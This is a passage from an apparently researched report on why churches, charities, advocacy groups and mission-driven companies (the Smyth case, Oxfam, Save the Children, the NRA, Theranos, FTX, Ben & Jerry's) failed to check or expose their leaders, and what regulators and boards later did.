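In July 2013 a victim who held office in the Church of England told the safeguarding adviser in the diocese of Ely about the abuse. (Safeguarding is the British term for protecting children and vulnerable adults.) The adviser spoke to the local police and told her bishop, who wrote to a bishop in Cape Town, where Smyth was living. The office of the archbishop of Canterbury, Justin Welby, also learned of the case. Welby had known Smyth from the camps in the 1970s.

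The case then stalled. The police officer took the call as a request for advice and recorded no crime, though she recalls sending intelligence to the police force for the area where the beatings had happened. Welby's staff told him that the police were handling the matter. A brief reply came from Cape Town, but nobody followed it up effectively. Ely's safeguarding group referred the case to the national Church, which did not take it up. The following May, the adviser told a victim that she could not compel anyone in South Africa to respond.

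Makin describes a pattern in which people believed that someone else had taken responsibility. They thought that passing on a message counted as acting, and the process failed at the last step. Much of this can be explained without faith or fear of lawsuits. Welby's chaplain recalled that the office received a safeguarding referral every couple of weeks, and that this one had not seemed remarkable. An archbishop also has no direct command over the dioceses.

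The Titus Trust, the charity that succeeded the Iwerne Trust, had much better evidence. One of its trustees had Ruston's report in a sealed envelope, which a former camp leader had given him with instructions to open it only if the need arose. He opened it in November 2013. Fletcher, also a trustee, had known its contents since 1982. The rest of the board learned about the report only in the summer of 2014. The trustee with the envelope denies concealing anything and says he was trying to act in the charity's interests. Once the full board knew, it took legal advice, and in September a recently hired operations director went to the police.

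Five police forces heard something about Smyth between 2013 and 2016, but a full investigation, which might have led to a trial, began only after Channel 4 News broadcast the story in February 2017. Smyth died in August 2018, before the police could question him.

Makin concluded that Welby and the bishop of Ely could and should have had Smyth formally reported in 2013. Welby announced his resignation within days of the review's publication in November 2024. He has since admitted that he "personally failed to ensure" an energetic investigation. According to Christian Today's *Church of England releases final report on Makin Review*, he also contests some of the findings, including that nobody had properly reported the allegations to the police.

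### L'Arche and its founder

L'Arche is an international federation of communities where people with and without intellectual disabilities live together. Its founder, the Catholic layman Jean Vanier, was regarded almost as a saint when he died in May 2019. In February 2020 L'Arche published the results of an inquiry it had commissioned, which found that Vanier had drawn at least six women, none of them disabled, into manipulative sexual relationships. In January 2023 it published a much longer study by a commission of scholars, who found that there had been at least 25 women. The commission traced the abuse back to the 1950s and to Vanier's mentor, a priest whom the Catholic Church had punished in 1956.

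L'Arche's leaders published conclusions about Vanier, whom many members revered, without being forced to by a court or regulator. They then paid for a second inquiry, whose findings were worse. But this came too late to check Vanier, who had kept his standing for more than half a century. RZIM also investigated its founder only after his death. People in both organizations may have found it easier to doubt their founder after his death than to confront him earlier.

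L'Arche went on running its communities after both reports, which is some evidence against Fletcher's fear that disclosure would damage "the work of God". One organization cannot prove that disclosure is safe, and L'Arche's daily work depended less on its founder's name than RZIM's did. Still, the men who kept Smyth's secret had no good reason to be so sure that revealing it would do damage.

### Belief, reputation and the fear of being sued

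Fear of lawsuits was strongest among the Southern Baptists, where it shaped many decisions. It was much less prominent in England in 1982, when the letters focused on reputation. Lawyers did not always favor silence. The Titus Trust's lawyers advised it not to pay for a victim's counseling, on the grounds that it bore no responsibility for Smyth. But they also advised that his conduct was probably criminal, and the report to the police followed.

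Fear of losing donations is harder to document as a reason for inaction. RZIM's directors had reason to worry about donations, but the published findings give little direct evidence that they did. Smyth's donors seem to have been fellow believers more than a constraint on him, since some kept giving after the resignations of 1989.

A company protects its reputation to protect its sales, but an evangelist may sincerely think that a scandal will cost people their salvation. Fletcher gave the evangelist's reason, but his own standing depended on the camps, so he had plenty to gain from believing it. Anthony Cordle, who had advised Smyth in 1982, is a better example of sincere devotion. In 2015 a South African judge who was worried about her son asked Cordle about Smyth, and Cordle told her to have nothing to do with him. Yet in 2018, after Smyth had been exposed on television, Cordle was visiting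 him every week for spiritual guidance. Makin reports no job or money that depended on the friendship. Cordle stayed devoted to Smyth despite knowing things that would have ended most friendships, although he was not a trustee deciding what to do about a complaint.

People outside the evangelical circle kept quiet too. Winchester College's headmaster learned of the abuse in September 1982 and banned Smyth from the school, but the police did not hear of it. Two psychiatrists also knew and did not report it. Makin points to deference to Smyth as a senior barrister, the closed world of English private schools, and people's habit of describing the beatings as excessive discipline. These could have protected Smyth even without a shared mission, but belief probably added to them by giving his friends a reason to see silence as a duty.

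How much it added is uncertain, partly because of the inquiry's scope. Thatcher (2024) objects in *No Lessons Learned?* that the inquiry's terms of reference excluded the theology of Smyth and of the networks that supported him. He argues that the Church will not learn the causes of the abuse until it examines its own teaching. Makin does record that some people dealing with Smyth trusted that "God will come up with a plan", and that this may have distracted them from stopping him.

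The people who complained were also mostly believers. They included Smyth's victims, RZIM's employees, Lyell, and the two pastors who wrote the Southern Baptist motion of 2021. This is only weak evidence for Packer over the halo hypothesis, because nearly everyone close enough to a church to notice anything is a believer. Those who objected and those who protected the leader differed more often in position than in belief. The protectors tended to hold office and would have had to answer for a scandal.

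### What has changed since

RZIM largely shut down rather than reform. Eternity News' *Accounts of spiritual abuse, sexting and rape in investigation of Ravi Zacharias* links to reports that it was giving up its work defending the faith and winding down its global operations.

Within days of the Guidepost report, the Southern Baptist Executive Committee released its 205-page list of accused sexual abusers (Meyer and Bharath, 2022, *Southern Baptist leaders release a previously secret list of accused sexual abusers*). In June 2022 the messengers voted for a public database to warn churches about abusive ministers, much like the one the Committee had rejected in 2008. In early 2025 the database still contained no names, and the Committee's president said it was not a current priority.

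The Church of England has gone further, at least in its formal commitments. In November 2025 it accepted all 27 of Makin's recommendations, three of them only in part (Church Times, 2025). A final report on its response followed in June 2026. According to the Church's announcement, reproduced in Thinking Anglicans' *Final report published on response to Makin recommendations* (2026), church officers must now follow mandatory safeguarding codes, and serious disciplinary cases against clergy no longer have a time limit. The Church has also introduced independent audits of dioceses, strengthened its whistleblowing arrangements and clarified when people must report concerns to the authorities. The clearer reporting rules address a problem from 2013, when several people believed that someone had already made a report and nobody checked.

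Makin recommended an independent safeguarding body so that senior clergy would not oversee themselves. The body was still in development in June 2026, and it is still needed. *Independent review finds Church of England safeguarding response re-traumatised abuse survivor* reports that a later inquiry found safeguarding culture varied widely between dioceses and depended heavily on local leaders.

The Church has also not settled what a priest should do after hearing about abuse in confession. In late 1981 or early 1982, a student told John Woolmer, a teacher at Winchester College, that he was worried about something "very serious" involving abuse. Woolmer thought the seal of the confessional bound him and did not pursue the matter.

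## Why did charity and advocacy boards protect their chief executives?

Save the Children UK, Oxfam GB and the National Rifle Association (NRA) each had a board with legal power over its chief executive and an outside regulator that could investigate. Official inquiries into the two British charities, and a jury in the NRA's case, later found that all three had mishandled serious concerns about senior people. At Save the Children UK, most trustees did not know that staff had complained about the chief executive. Oxfam GB's trustees did learn of sexual misconduct by senior staff in Haiti, but the charity told its regulator and donors much less. Oxfam is a less direct example than the other two, because the most senior person accused ran a country program, not the charity. The NRA, an American gun rights group, ignored or punished insiders who raised concerns.

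### Complaints that stopped at the chair

On 13 January 2012, a woman who worked for Save the Children UK told its human resources (HR) department that the chief executive, Justin Forsyth, had behaved inappropriately toward her and had continued after she challenged him. HR let her choose between a formal complaint, which would lead to an investigation, and an informal one, and she chose the informal one. On 17 January the chair of trustees, Alan Parker, spoke to Forsyth, who agreed to write a letter of apology. Parker asked one other trustee to oversee the matter. Most of the board heard nothing about it, according to the Charity Commission's *Statement of the Results of an Inquiry*, published in March 2020.

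In March 2015 two more women complained to HR about Forsyth. They also chose the informal route because they wanted to keep a good working relationship with him. They put their concerns to him at a meeting with HR and the vice chair, and he apologized. HR told Parker that it "remained concerned regarding the leadership culture", but again the full board heard nothing.

HR wrongly believed that the charity could not take disciplinary action over an informal complaint. Under the written policy, the charity could pursue a case whatever the complainant chose. In 2015 HR also obtained legal advice that pointed toward a proper investigation, but the chair and vice chair never learned of that part of the advice. As a result, the women who complained had to decide, in practice, whether the chief executive would be investigated, while they still worked for him.

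The board acted quickly on a complaint that did reach it. On 12 August 2015 staff reported allegations against Brendan Cox, the director of policy. Two days later trustees met and decided to convene a disciplinary panel that included an independent lawyer and a senior barrister. Cox resigned before the hearing, saying he was dissatisfied with the process and that people had spread exaggerated versions of the complaints. The remaining trustees first learned about Forsyth in those same few days, when the woman who had complained in 2012 came forward again, upset by more recent allegations of similar behavior.

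The trustees hired a law firm, Lewis Silkin, which found that the charity had not properly investigated any of the three complaints against Forsyth. On 16 October the trustees unanimously decided not to reopen them. Forsyth resigned the next day. When recruiters later asked the new chair, Peter Bennett-Jones, for a reference, he described Forsyth's skills and experience and did not mention the complaints. The Charity Commission accepted that Bennett-Jones could not have disclosed them, since the charity had never begun a disciplinary process.

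The Commission found mismanagement on two counts. The charity did not tell the full board about the complaints until August 2015, and when it wrote to the regulator that September it described Forsyth only as a "different senior staff member". The Commission did not try to decide whether the allegations were justified. Forsyth had accepted some of the 2012 allegations and disputed others, and Lewis Silkin thought a proper process could conceivably have ended the same way.

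The trustees' main defense was that they had done what the complainants asked. Lewis Silkin found no evidence that Parker or the other trustees involved had pressed anyone to keep a complaint informal. Devex's *Save the Children UK 'mismanaged' sexual misconduct complaints* reports that Parker denied a cover-up when the story reached the newspapers in 2018, and later resigned. Bennett-Jones had to defend his decision to withhold the full text of Lewis Silkin's second report, on the charity's culture, from most of the board. He feared leaks, though the report's author briefed those trustees orally. The Charity Commission accepted that he acted in good faith, but pointed out that a reading room or numbered copies would have dealt with the risk of leaks.

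In 2018 Save the Children commissioned another review of its culture from Suzanne Shale, an ethics expert. Almost one in five staff said they had experienced harassment or discrimination in the previous three years, according to BBC News' *Save the Children review details harassment of staff*. Shale found that some people still did not report it, and that the charity needed to build trust in its investigations, particularly those of senior staff. The charity could find no record of giving the board a clear plan for carrying out the 2015 recommendations, and key members of the committee overseeing that work had not seen them.

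Devotion to the cause explains little of this. Most trustees never heard about the complaints, so they could not have excused them, and HR's mistake about the rules could have happened at a company with no charitable mission. The few trustees who did know may have felt loyal to Forsyth, but the published evidence doesn't show it. The minutes of the trustees' August 2015 meeting put doing right by the individuals ahead of reputational risk, "in that order of priority". Concern for reputation is easier to see in 2018, when the charity told the public that two trustees had carried out "two separate investigations", although they had actually overseen two informal settlements.

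### What Oxfam told its regulator

After the earthquake of January 2010, Oxfam GB increased its staff in Haiti sevenfold. That year the country director learned of allegations that three international staff were using prostitutes. The allegations apparently went no further than the managers in Haiti. The following year the director admitted to using prostitutes himself, in a residence that Oxfam paid for. He therefore had good reason to block such complaints, which normally went through him to reach head office.

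Complaints finally reached Oxfam's senior managers in Oxford on 12 July 2011. Investigators arrived in Haiti on 23 July and interviewed about 40 witnesses. Oxfam dismissed four people, and three more resigned, including the director. By 17 October every trustee had the investigation report. In *An alternative perspective to the regulator's inquiry report on Oxfam*, Andrew Hind (2019), the Charity Commission's chief executive until 2010, uses this timeline to argue that the charity's leaders got far more right than wrong. He has a good case for the period after the complaints reached Oxford, when Oxfam took about three months to investigate, remove the staff and brief the board.

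Oxfam treated the director more gently than some of his subordinates. A chronology published by the UK Parliament records that Oxfam allowed him "a phased and dignified exit" if he cooperated fully with the rest of the investigation. The Commission concluded that Oxfam appeared to have treated senior staff more leniently than junior staff. Oxfam's former managers replied that the cases differed. Hind explains that some of the others were also accused of bullying, and that the managers doubted the director had broken the code of conduct. The code banned paying beneficiaries for sex but did not clearly ban paying anyone else where local law allowed it. The managers also wanted his help in removing the others.

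In late August 2011 Oxfam told the Charity Commission that it was investigating inappropriate sexual behavior, bullying, harassment and intimidation, and that there was no allegation or evidence of abuse of beneficiaries. It did not mention prostitution, or that its own investigators could not rule out that some of those involved were minors. Its assurance also depended on counting only people who received its aid directly as beneficiaries, while the Commission counted everyone affected by the earthquake. After The Times published the details in February 2018, the Charity Commission (2018) said it would have approached the matter differently had it known them.

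The Commission's inquiry, published in June 2019, found mismanagement in Oxfam's handling of Haiti and in its wider safeguarding work. It concluded that Oxfam's reports to donors and the regulator were "not as full and frank" as they should have been, and that a desire to protect its reputation and donor relationships had at times influenced what it disclosed. It found no record of a cover-up. The Directory of Social Change's *Rough Justice* called unjust the finding that Oxfam's culture tolerated poor behavior, and maintained that the trustees had acted honestly and reasonably. The former leaders, however, conceded through a law firm that although they had acted immediately in 2011, their efforts then and afterwards "were insufficient", as Civil Society's *Charity Commission publishes highly critical report about culture and safeguarding at Oxfam* (2019) reports.

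Hind's defense applies to Haiti, but much less to the years that followed. Between 2015 and 2017, Oxfam's safeguarding staff warned that they had too few people and too little money. According to the Charity Commission, Oxfam promised more resources but had still not delivered them in 2017, and its trustees lacked the oversight systems to spot serious failures in case handling, such as poor record-keeping. INEQE's *Oxfam GB Independent Safeguarding Review* (2018) found that in 2015 Oxfam had sent the regulator a single list of 122 incidents from the previous four years, sometimes without the most basic information. People with the power to act had heard the warning and did too little, even though they had no particular colleague to protect.

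Fear for funding is better documented at Oxfam than at Save the Children, though the Commission called it only an "impression" and cited no letter or minute giving it as a reason. The fear was realistic. After the story broke, Oxfam lost 7,000 regular donors worth £14 million, according to The Week's *Oxfam criticised by regulator over Haiti sex claims*. Some of those donors presumably left because Oxfam had said so little in 2011. Oxfam also agreed to stop bidding for new British government money until ministers were satisfied with its standards, according to DFID's *Response to Charity Commission report on Oxfam* (2019).

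In a charity, concern for money is hard to separate from concern for the cause. The former leaders pointed out that in 2011 Oxfam was supplying water to half a million people in Haiti. A manager with nothing personal to gain could have kept a report vague for the sake of those people. De Bruin Cardoso would call that moral justification, and from outside it would look the same as protecting the budget.

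### Insiders who objected at the NRA

Wayne LaPierre ran the NRA for more than 30 years. In 2019 the news site The Trace reported that a small group of insiders and suppliers had taken millions of dollars from the NRA's budget through unearned payments and sweetheart deals. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, drew on that reporting when she sued the NRA and four of its current and former executives in August 2020.

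On 23 February 2024 a jury found that LaPierre had violated his fiduciary duties and should repay almost $4.4 million to the NRA. It ordered the former treasurer, Wilson Phillips, to repay $2 million. It also found the general counsel, John Frazer, liable, but The Trace (2024) reports that he owed nothing and that the jury saw no cause to remove him.

The jury also found that the NRA itself had failed to manage its assets properly and had omitted or misrepresented information in its tax filings, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports. According to ABC 17 News' *NRA found liable in corruption case*, the jury also found that the NRA had no adequate whistleblower policy and had either failed to investigate the concerns of eight whistleblowers or retaliated against them. James lost one claim because she had not proved that LaPierre's post-employment contract lacked proper board approval.

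The NRA's lawyer said the verdict showed that the organization was the victim of former executives and suppliers who had acted in secret. This claim has some merit, since the money LaPierre and Phillips owe goes to the NRA. Shooting Sports USA's *NRA Responds To New York Trial Verdict* adds that James had alleged losses of more than $64 million over three years, about ten times what the jury awarded, and had dropped half of her whistleblower allegations before the jury deliberated. But eight insiders had tried to warn the organization, so secrecy is a poor excuse. The judge seems to have blamed the NRA's internal checks too. Newsday reports that he barred everyone who had served on the audit committee between 2014 and 2022 from sitting on it again, and required the full board to choose their successors.

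The simplest explanation for the executives' behavior is self-interest, since they were spending the NRA's money on themselves or approving payments to their colleagues. The jury was not asked about the directors' motives, so the verdict doesn't show why they protected LaPierre. Their commitment to the cause may have made it harder for them to listen to critics. James had campaigned on a promise to investigate the NRA's nonprofit status, and she first asked the court to dissolve the organization. A member who questioned LaPierre's travel bills could easily have looked like her ally, much as Republicans who backed Harris looked disloyal to Trump's supporters.

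### What a regulator could compel

The Charity Commission used two formal powers against Oxfam in June 2019. The first was an official warning, which puts a breach on the charity's public record but changes little by itself. The Commission issued only about 20 warnings and notices of warnings between 2017 and 2019, according to Devex's *What does the Charity Commission's official warning mean for Oxfam*. The second was a direction under section 84 of the Charities Act 2011, which orders trustees to take specific steps. Oxfam's trustees had to submit an action plan for approval, report on their progress, and let an independent assessor check the results.

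Oxfam had broken its earlier promises on safeguarding without much consequence, and the direction made it harder to do so again. The plan grew to 100 actions. The Charity Commission's *Charity inquiry follow-up* (2021) records that Oxfam had fully completed 69 of them by September 2020 and that most of the rest were well advanced. The assessor left out two actions that required changes to the code of conduct, because the British charity could not rewrite the international confederation's code alone.

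The Commission took no formal action against Save the Children UK, which had already begun to reform. The charity reintroduced performance reviews for trustees and gave responsibility for whistleblowing to a trustee who did not handle safeguarding. The Commission warned that it would treat any failure to finish the work as evidence of misconduct or mismanagement. It also acknowledged that it "cannot enforce healthy internal cultures in charities" and cannot rule on individual complaints by staff. The women who complained about Forsyth therefore never got a finding from the charity or the Commission on what he had done.

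New York's attorney general had to persuade a court, but the court could recover money and ban individuals. In December 2024 Judge Joel Cohen ordered 13 governance reforms and refused seven others that the attorney general wanted, according to Insurance Journal (2024). The NRA had to change how it elects its board and hire a compliance consultant approved by the court. LaPierre may not serve as an officer or director for ten years. An appeals court unanimously upheld the repayment and the ban on 2 June 2026. LaPierre had argued only about the law and had not disputed the jury's findings, according to AmmoLand's *LaPierre Loses NRA Appeal, Members Win Millions* (2026).

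The court also limited what James could do. In 2022 it ruled that corruption among the NRA's leaders, even if she proved it, would not justify dissolving the organization (Crowell & Moring, *New York Supreme Court Shoots Down New York Attorney General’s Bid*, 2022). In July 2024 Cohen declined to appoint an independent monitor over the NRA's finances, according to Michigan Public (2024).

None of these regulators removed a sitting chief executive. Forsyth resigned more than two years before the Commission opened its inquiry, and LaPierre announced his resignation just before the trial, more than three years after James sued. Journalists exposed each case before the formal inquiry or lawsuit began. The Commission had received reports from both charities years earlier, but each report left out the most important fact.

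A board can also act without waiting for a regulator. In December 2025 Oxfam GB's board forced out its chief executive, Halima Begum, after a review of concerns about her leadership. One trustee, Balwant Singh, said she had then suffered "intentionally brutal retaliation" in the press. Begum had lodged a grievance alleging sexism, racism and bullying by the former chair, Charles Gurassa, who denies it. In July 2026 an employment lawyer commissioned by the board to review the case concluded that the trustees had acted in good faith and within their powers, according to Civil Society's *Trustees acted ‘in good faith’ over CEO’s departure, Oxfam-commissioned review finds* (2026). The board did not publish the full review, citing legal proceedings, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether the board dealt properly with a failing leader or wronged a capable one.

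## What went wrong in companies that put a mission first?

Unlike a charity, a company has owners who stand to lose money if its leader is dishonest or wrong. But owners did little to restrain the founders of Theranos, a blood-testing company, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Both founders promised to do great good, and juries later convicted both of fraud. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had the opposite problem. It kept a board to guard its social mission when it sold itself in 2000, but most of that board's members have now left under rules the present owner introduced.

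### Theranos and the directors who could not outvote its founder

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was 19. She promised cheap tests for a wide range of conditions from a few drops of blood, so that doctors would catch diseases early and fewer people would lose loved ones too soon. By 2014 investors valued the company at about $9 billion. Its directors included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and a former defense secretary, William Perry. Few of them had any medical training, and most had made their careers in government, the military or finance.

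Theranos's board came close to removing Elizabeth Holmes in 2008. According to the journalist John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018), two senior employees warned a director that her revenue forecasts were unrealistic. The directors investigated and decided to replace her as chief executive, but she changed their minds in a meeting of about two hours. She then fired both employees.

Five years later the directors had much less power. Holmes arranged for each of her shares to carry 100 votes, which gave her more than 99% of the vote. If the directors had dismissed her, she could have replaced them. Shultz later testified that the board never took votes because Holmes would do whatever she decided.

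Tyler Shultz, George's grandson, and Erika Cheung joined the company in 2013, soon after leaving university, because they believed in its mission. Both worked with the company's own testing devices, which often failed quality checks. They saw colleagues throw out inconvenient results until the remaining ones looked acceptable. Cheung raised the problem with her managers and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, who dismissed her concerns. Shultz wrote to Holmes in early 2014. She passed his email to Balwani, whose reply belittled him, and Shultz resigned. Cheung left at about the same time.

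They also took their concerns to George Shultz, who as a director needed to hear them. He did not believe them. He thought Theranos devices were already in use in medical helicopters and operating rooms, while his two visitors knew that the devices barely worked in the company's own laboratory. Like many directors, he relied on the chief executive for his picture of the company, but he had also heard a first-hand account from a grandson he loved and dismissed it. This is some of the best evidence that admiration for a leader can keep a director from doing his job, although Theranos gave its directors stock, which may also have influenced him.

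Once the company suspected Tyler Shultz and Cheung of talking to Carreyrou, it put legal pressure on both. In 2015 its lawyers confronted Shultz at his grandfather's house and pressed him to sign statements about his contacts with the press. He refused, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defense. A man waiting outside Cheung's new workplace handed her a letter threatening a lawsuit. It was addressed to a place where she had only just begun staying.

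That September, Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories. Inspectors arrived within days. In January 2016 the agency told Theranos that its laboratory in Newark, California, posed immediate jeopardy to patients' health. Theranos then voided two years of results from its devices. In July the agency revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from running any laboratory for two years.

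CMS inspectors had several advantages over the board. They knew how a laboratory should work, they could demand the records, and Holmes had no say over their jobs. Their task was also easier. They only had to compare test records with the rules, while a director who believed Cheung would have had to conclude that Holmes was misleading everyone.

Even so, the regulator depended on an insider. When a state inspector visited in late 2013, Theranos showed her a room of ordinary commercial analyzers and kept her away from the room with its own devices. Cheung told CMS in her letter what to look for.

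### FTX and the movement that trusted its founder

Sam Bankman-Fried practiced what effective altruists call earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate most of the income. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible. Bankman-Fried founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX in 2019. Investors put about $1.8 billion into FTX, which filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 after customers tried to withdraw money that Alameda had spent. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

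John Ray, who took over as chief executive to handle the bankruptcy, had overseen the remains of Enron. In a court filing, he wrote that he had never "seen such a complete failure of corporate controls", as Semafor reports in *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018*. According to the same filing, many companies in the group had never held a board meeting. Ray could not find a complete list of their bank accounts or employees. Staff asked for payments in an online chat, and supervisors approved them with emojis.

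At Theranos, a complaint could at least reach a director, although the director failed to act on it. The FTX group barely had a board, so it hardly took a shared belief to make the board ineffective. An employee who suspected that Alameda was spending customers' money had nobody above Bankman-Fried to tell who was likely to act.

Belief matters more in explaining why people outside the company vouched for Bankman-Fried. Time's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that, from 2018, people told leaders of the effective altruism movement that he was unethical, duplicitous and negligent in running Alameda. Time's sources said the leaders played down the warnings and took his money. Bankman-Fried sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations, until 2019. The Centre did not tell Time why he left.

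These warnings came before FTX existed and concerned a young trading firm that had split in an angry dispute, so they cannot have been about stealing from FTX's customers. Someone hearing them could reasonably have wondered whether the losing side was exaggerating. But even without proof of a crime, the leaders could have asked for an outside look at how he ran his businesses before accepting large sums from him or praising him in public.

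In less than nine months of 2022, the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's main vehicle for giving, granted more than $160 million to causes the movement favored. More than $33 million of it went to organizations connected to William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement and advised the fund without pay. One person who had worked with MacAskill told Time that nobody would have given Bankman-Fried another chance if he had not been so rich. As with Oxfam's fear for its funding, it is hard to tell devotion to the cause from the desire for money to support it.

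The movement's main defense is that Bankman-Fried fooled its leaders along with everyone else. MacAskill wrote that he had trusted Bankman-Fried, and that "if he lied and misused customer funds he betrayed me". He also argued that Bankman-Fried had not lived by the movement's morals. The fund's staff and advisers, including MacAskill, resigned together within days of the collapse. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues called the outcome "heartbreaking" and apologized to the people whose grants they could no longer support. The defense is persuasive about the fraud, which professional investors with far more money at stake also missed, but weaker about the earlier reports on Bankman-Fried's character.

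Some of the criticism came from inside the movement. MacAskill acknowledged that his ideas had helped give FTX a good reputation, and wrote, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." Rebecca Kagan resigned from the board of Effective Ventures' American arm in 2023. She later explained that she had disagreed with how the organization and the movement's leaders acted before and after FTX's collapse, and she called for an outside investigation.

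Effective Ventures was the parent organization of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Two trustees of its British charity had ties to FTX's philanthropy. One was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and the other was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, according to Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted 'diligently' after FTX collapse*. The charity reported FTX's bankruptcy to the Charity Commission, which opened an inquiry in December 2022. Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024) puts FTX's donations to the charity at more than £3 million. The charity and Effective Ventures' American arm later agreed to return about $26.8 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate.

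The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that the trustees had complied with their legal duties and acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's funds after the collapse. The Commission had worried that the two trustees' FTX roles created conflicts of interest, but it found no evidence of improper conduct. In its response, Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the finding that it had "sought to put these things right at the earliest opportunity", which implies that there had been problems to fix.

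The inquiry covered the risk to the charity's assets, the trustees' compliance with their duties and the charity's governance. It did not cover whether the movement's leaders should have listened to the warnings in 2018. Effective Ventures also commissioned a law firm to investigate, and the firm found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. That investigation also left the 2018 warnings largely unexplained.

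### What Ben & Jerry's kept when it sold itself

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for political campaigns as well as ice cream. In April 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever agreed to buy it for $326 million. The founders said in the announcement, included in Unilever's *Schedule TO* (2000), that they "certainly would have preferred" to stay independent. Unilever had competed with other bidders, and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation (2026), the company's charitable arm, says in a court filing that Unilever told its lawyer to devise a form of governance that would make its bid stand out.

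The merger left the subsidiary with an unusually independent board. The merger agreement, a copy of which Cohen (2022) filed in court, set the board at 11 members. Seven were independent directors who would choose their own successors. Two came from a company called Meadowbrook Lane, Unilever appointed one, and the chief executive held the last seat. Unilever, as sole shareholder, had to elect the people the independent directors chose. It could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to in writing.

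The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. A majority of the board could block the chief executive's decisions on new products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark if it reasonably found them inconsistent with the brand's essential integrity. Unilever kept responsibility for finance and operations, and for anything the agreement did not give to the board. Unilever had the final say on the annual business plan. It had to consult a committee in good faith before hiring or dismissing the chief executive, but did not need the committee's consent.

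The board was responsible for the mission, while the person who carried it out worked for Unilever. The agreement also didn't clearly separate the social mission from operations. A public statement on a war could be part of the social mission, or it could belong to operations because it might threaten sales.

A less visible weakness was in a clause near the end of the agreement, on who could enforce it. The clause let individual directors sue over the appointment and removal of directors, but not to enforce the board's powers over the mission and the brand. The promises about those powers were between Unilever's subsidiary and Ben & Jerry's itself, which Unilever owned after the sale.

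### How the owner prevailed

The arrangement held for about two decades. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded the next year by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee, who could keep selling the ice cream there. Ben & Jerry's board voted 5 to 2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees against, according to Fortune (2022). Just Food reported that a judge refused to block the deal because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides then settled.

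The board sued again in November 2024. It accused Unilever of stopping the company four times from calling for a ceasefire in Gaza (Fortune, 2024) and of threatening to dismantle the board. It later added that Unilever had tried to suppress criticism of President Trump and had forced out a chief executive who supported the company's activism. Unilever denied censoring anyone and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily. Greenfield quit in protest in September 2025.

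Unilever spun off its ice cream business that December as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. New rules for the Ben & Jerry's board, including retroactive term limits and a code of conduct, made several long-serving directors ineligible. The chair, Anuradha Mittal, lost her seat that month. By September 2026, six of the eight directors had gone, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

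The directors call this a purge, while Unilever calls it a lawful use of the governance rules (BakeryandSnacks, *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase*, 2026). The merger agreement partly supports each side. It required every director to follow Unilever's code of business conduct, so Unilever always had some say over their behavior. But it also let directors serve any number of one-year terms and forbade removing them, and a rule that disqualifies a sitting director has much the same effect as removal.

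On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He wrote that the directors' powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's", according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026). He acknowledged that this was "in tension" with the clauses that gave the board its authority. The ruling was about who may sue, so it leaves open whether Unilever censored the company. The former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules, and claims over missed payments under the 2022 settlement can also proceed.

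Five days later Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors for the independent board and signaled that it would replace the Foundation. Cohen objected that the company had appointed the directors improperly, as Wells-Spackman (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*. A spokesperson answered that the appointments followed the merger agreement.

The Foundation is also short of money. It plans to suspend operations at the end of 2026 unless it wins its own legal challenge, and it blames an April 2025 decision to cut its funding (Vermont Business Magazine, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation suspends operations after funding cutoff by Unilever/Magnum*, 2026). Magnum disputes this and told Harvey that it was "firmly committed" to providing funds (*Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026). The merger agreement guaranteed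 the company's charitable giving for only ten years, after which the giving could end if the Foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

None of this has visibly hurt the business. Magnum reports that Ben & Jerry's sales grew by 9% in the first nine months of 2026. The brand's chief executive, Jochanan Senf, said it could still pursue its mission "in the current setup" (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*). Sales growth like this gives an owner little financial reason to restore the old board's power, though an investor quoted by Fortune (2026) argues that the social mission is what makes the brand valuable.

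### Shielded leaders and weak guardians

At Theranos and FTX, the mission made the leader look more trustworthy to people who might otherwise have asked harder questions. More skepticism would have helped George Shultz at Theranos. The directors of Ben & Jerry's were willing to confront the people in charge but could not make them comply, so more skepticism would not have helped Mittal. She needed a right to sue, a seat the owner could not take away, and funding the owner could not cut off.

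Protecting a company's mission from outside pressure can make its leaders harder to check. Founders often defend extra voting rights by saying they protect the company's purpose from impatient investors. Holmes's 100-vote shares would have done that very well, but they also protected her from her own board. A mission board that picks its own successors and that nobody can remove would be safe from a parent company, but no one would have authority over it if it went wrong.

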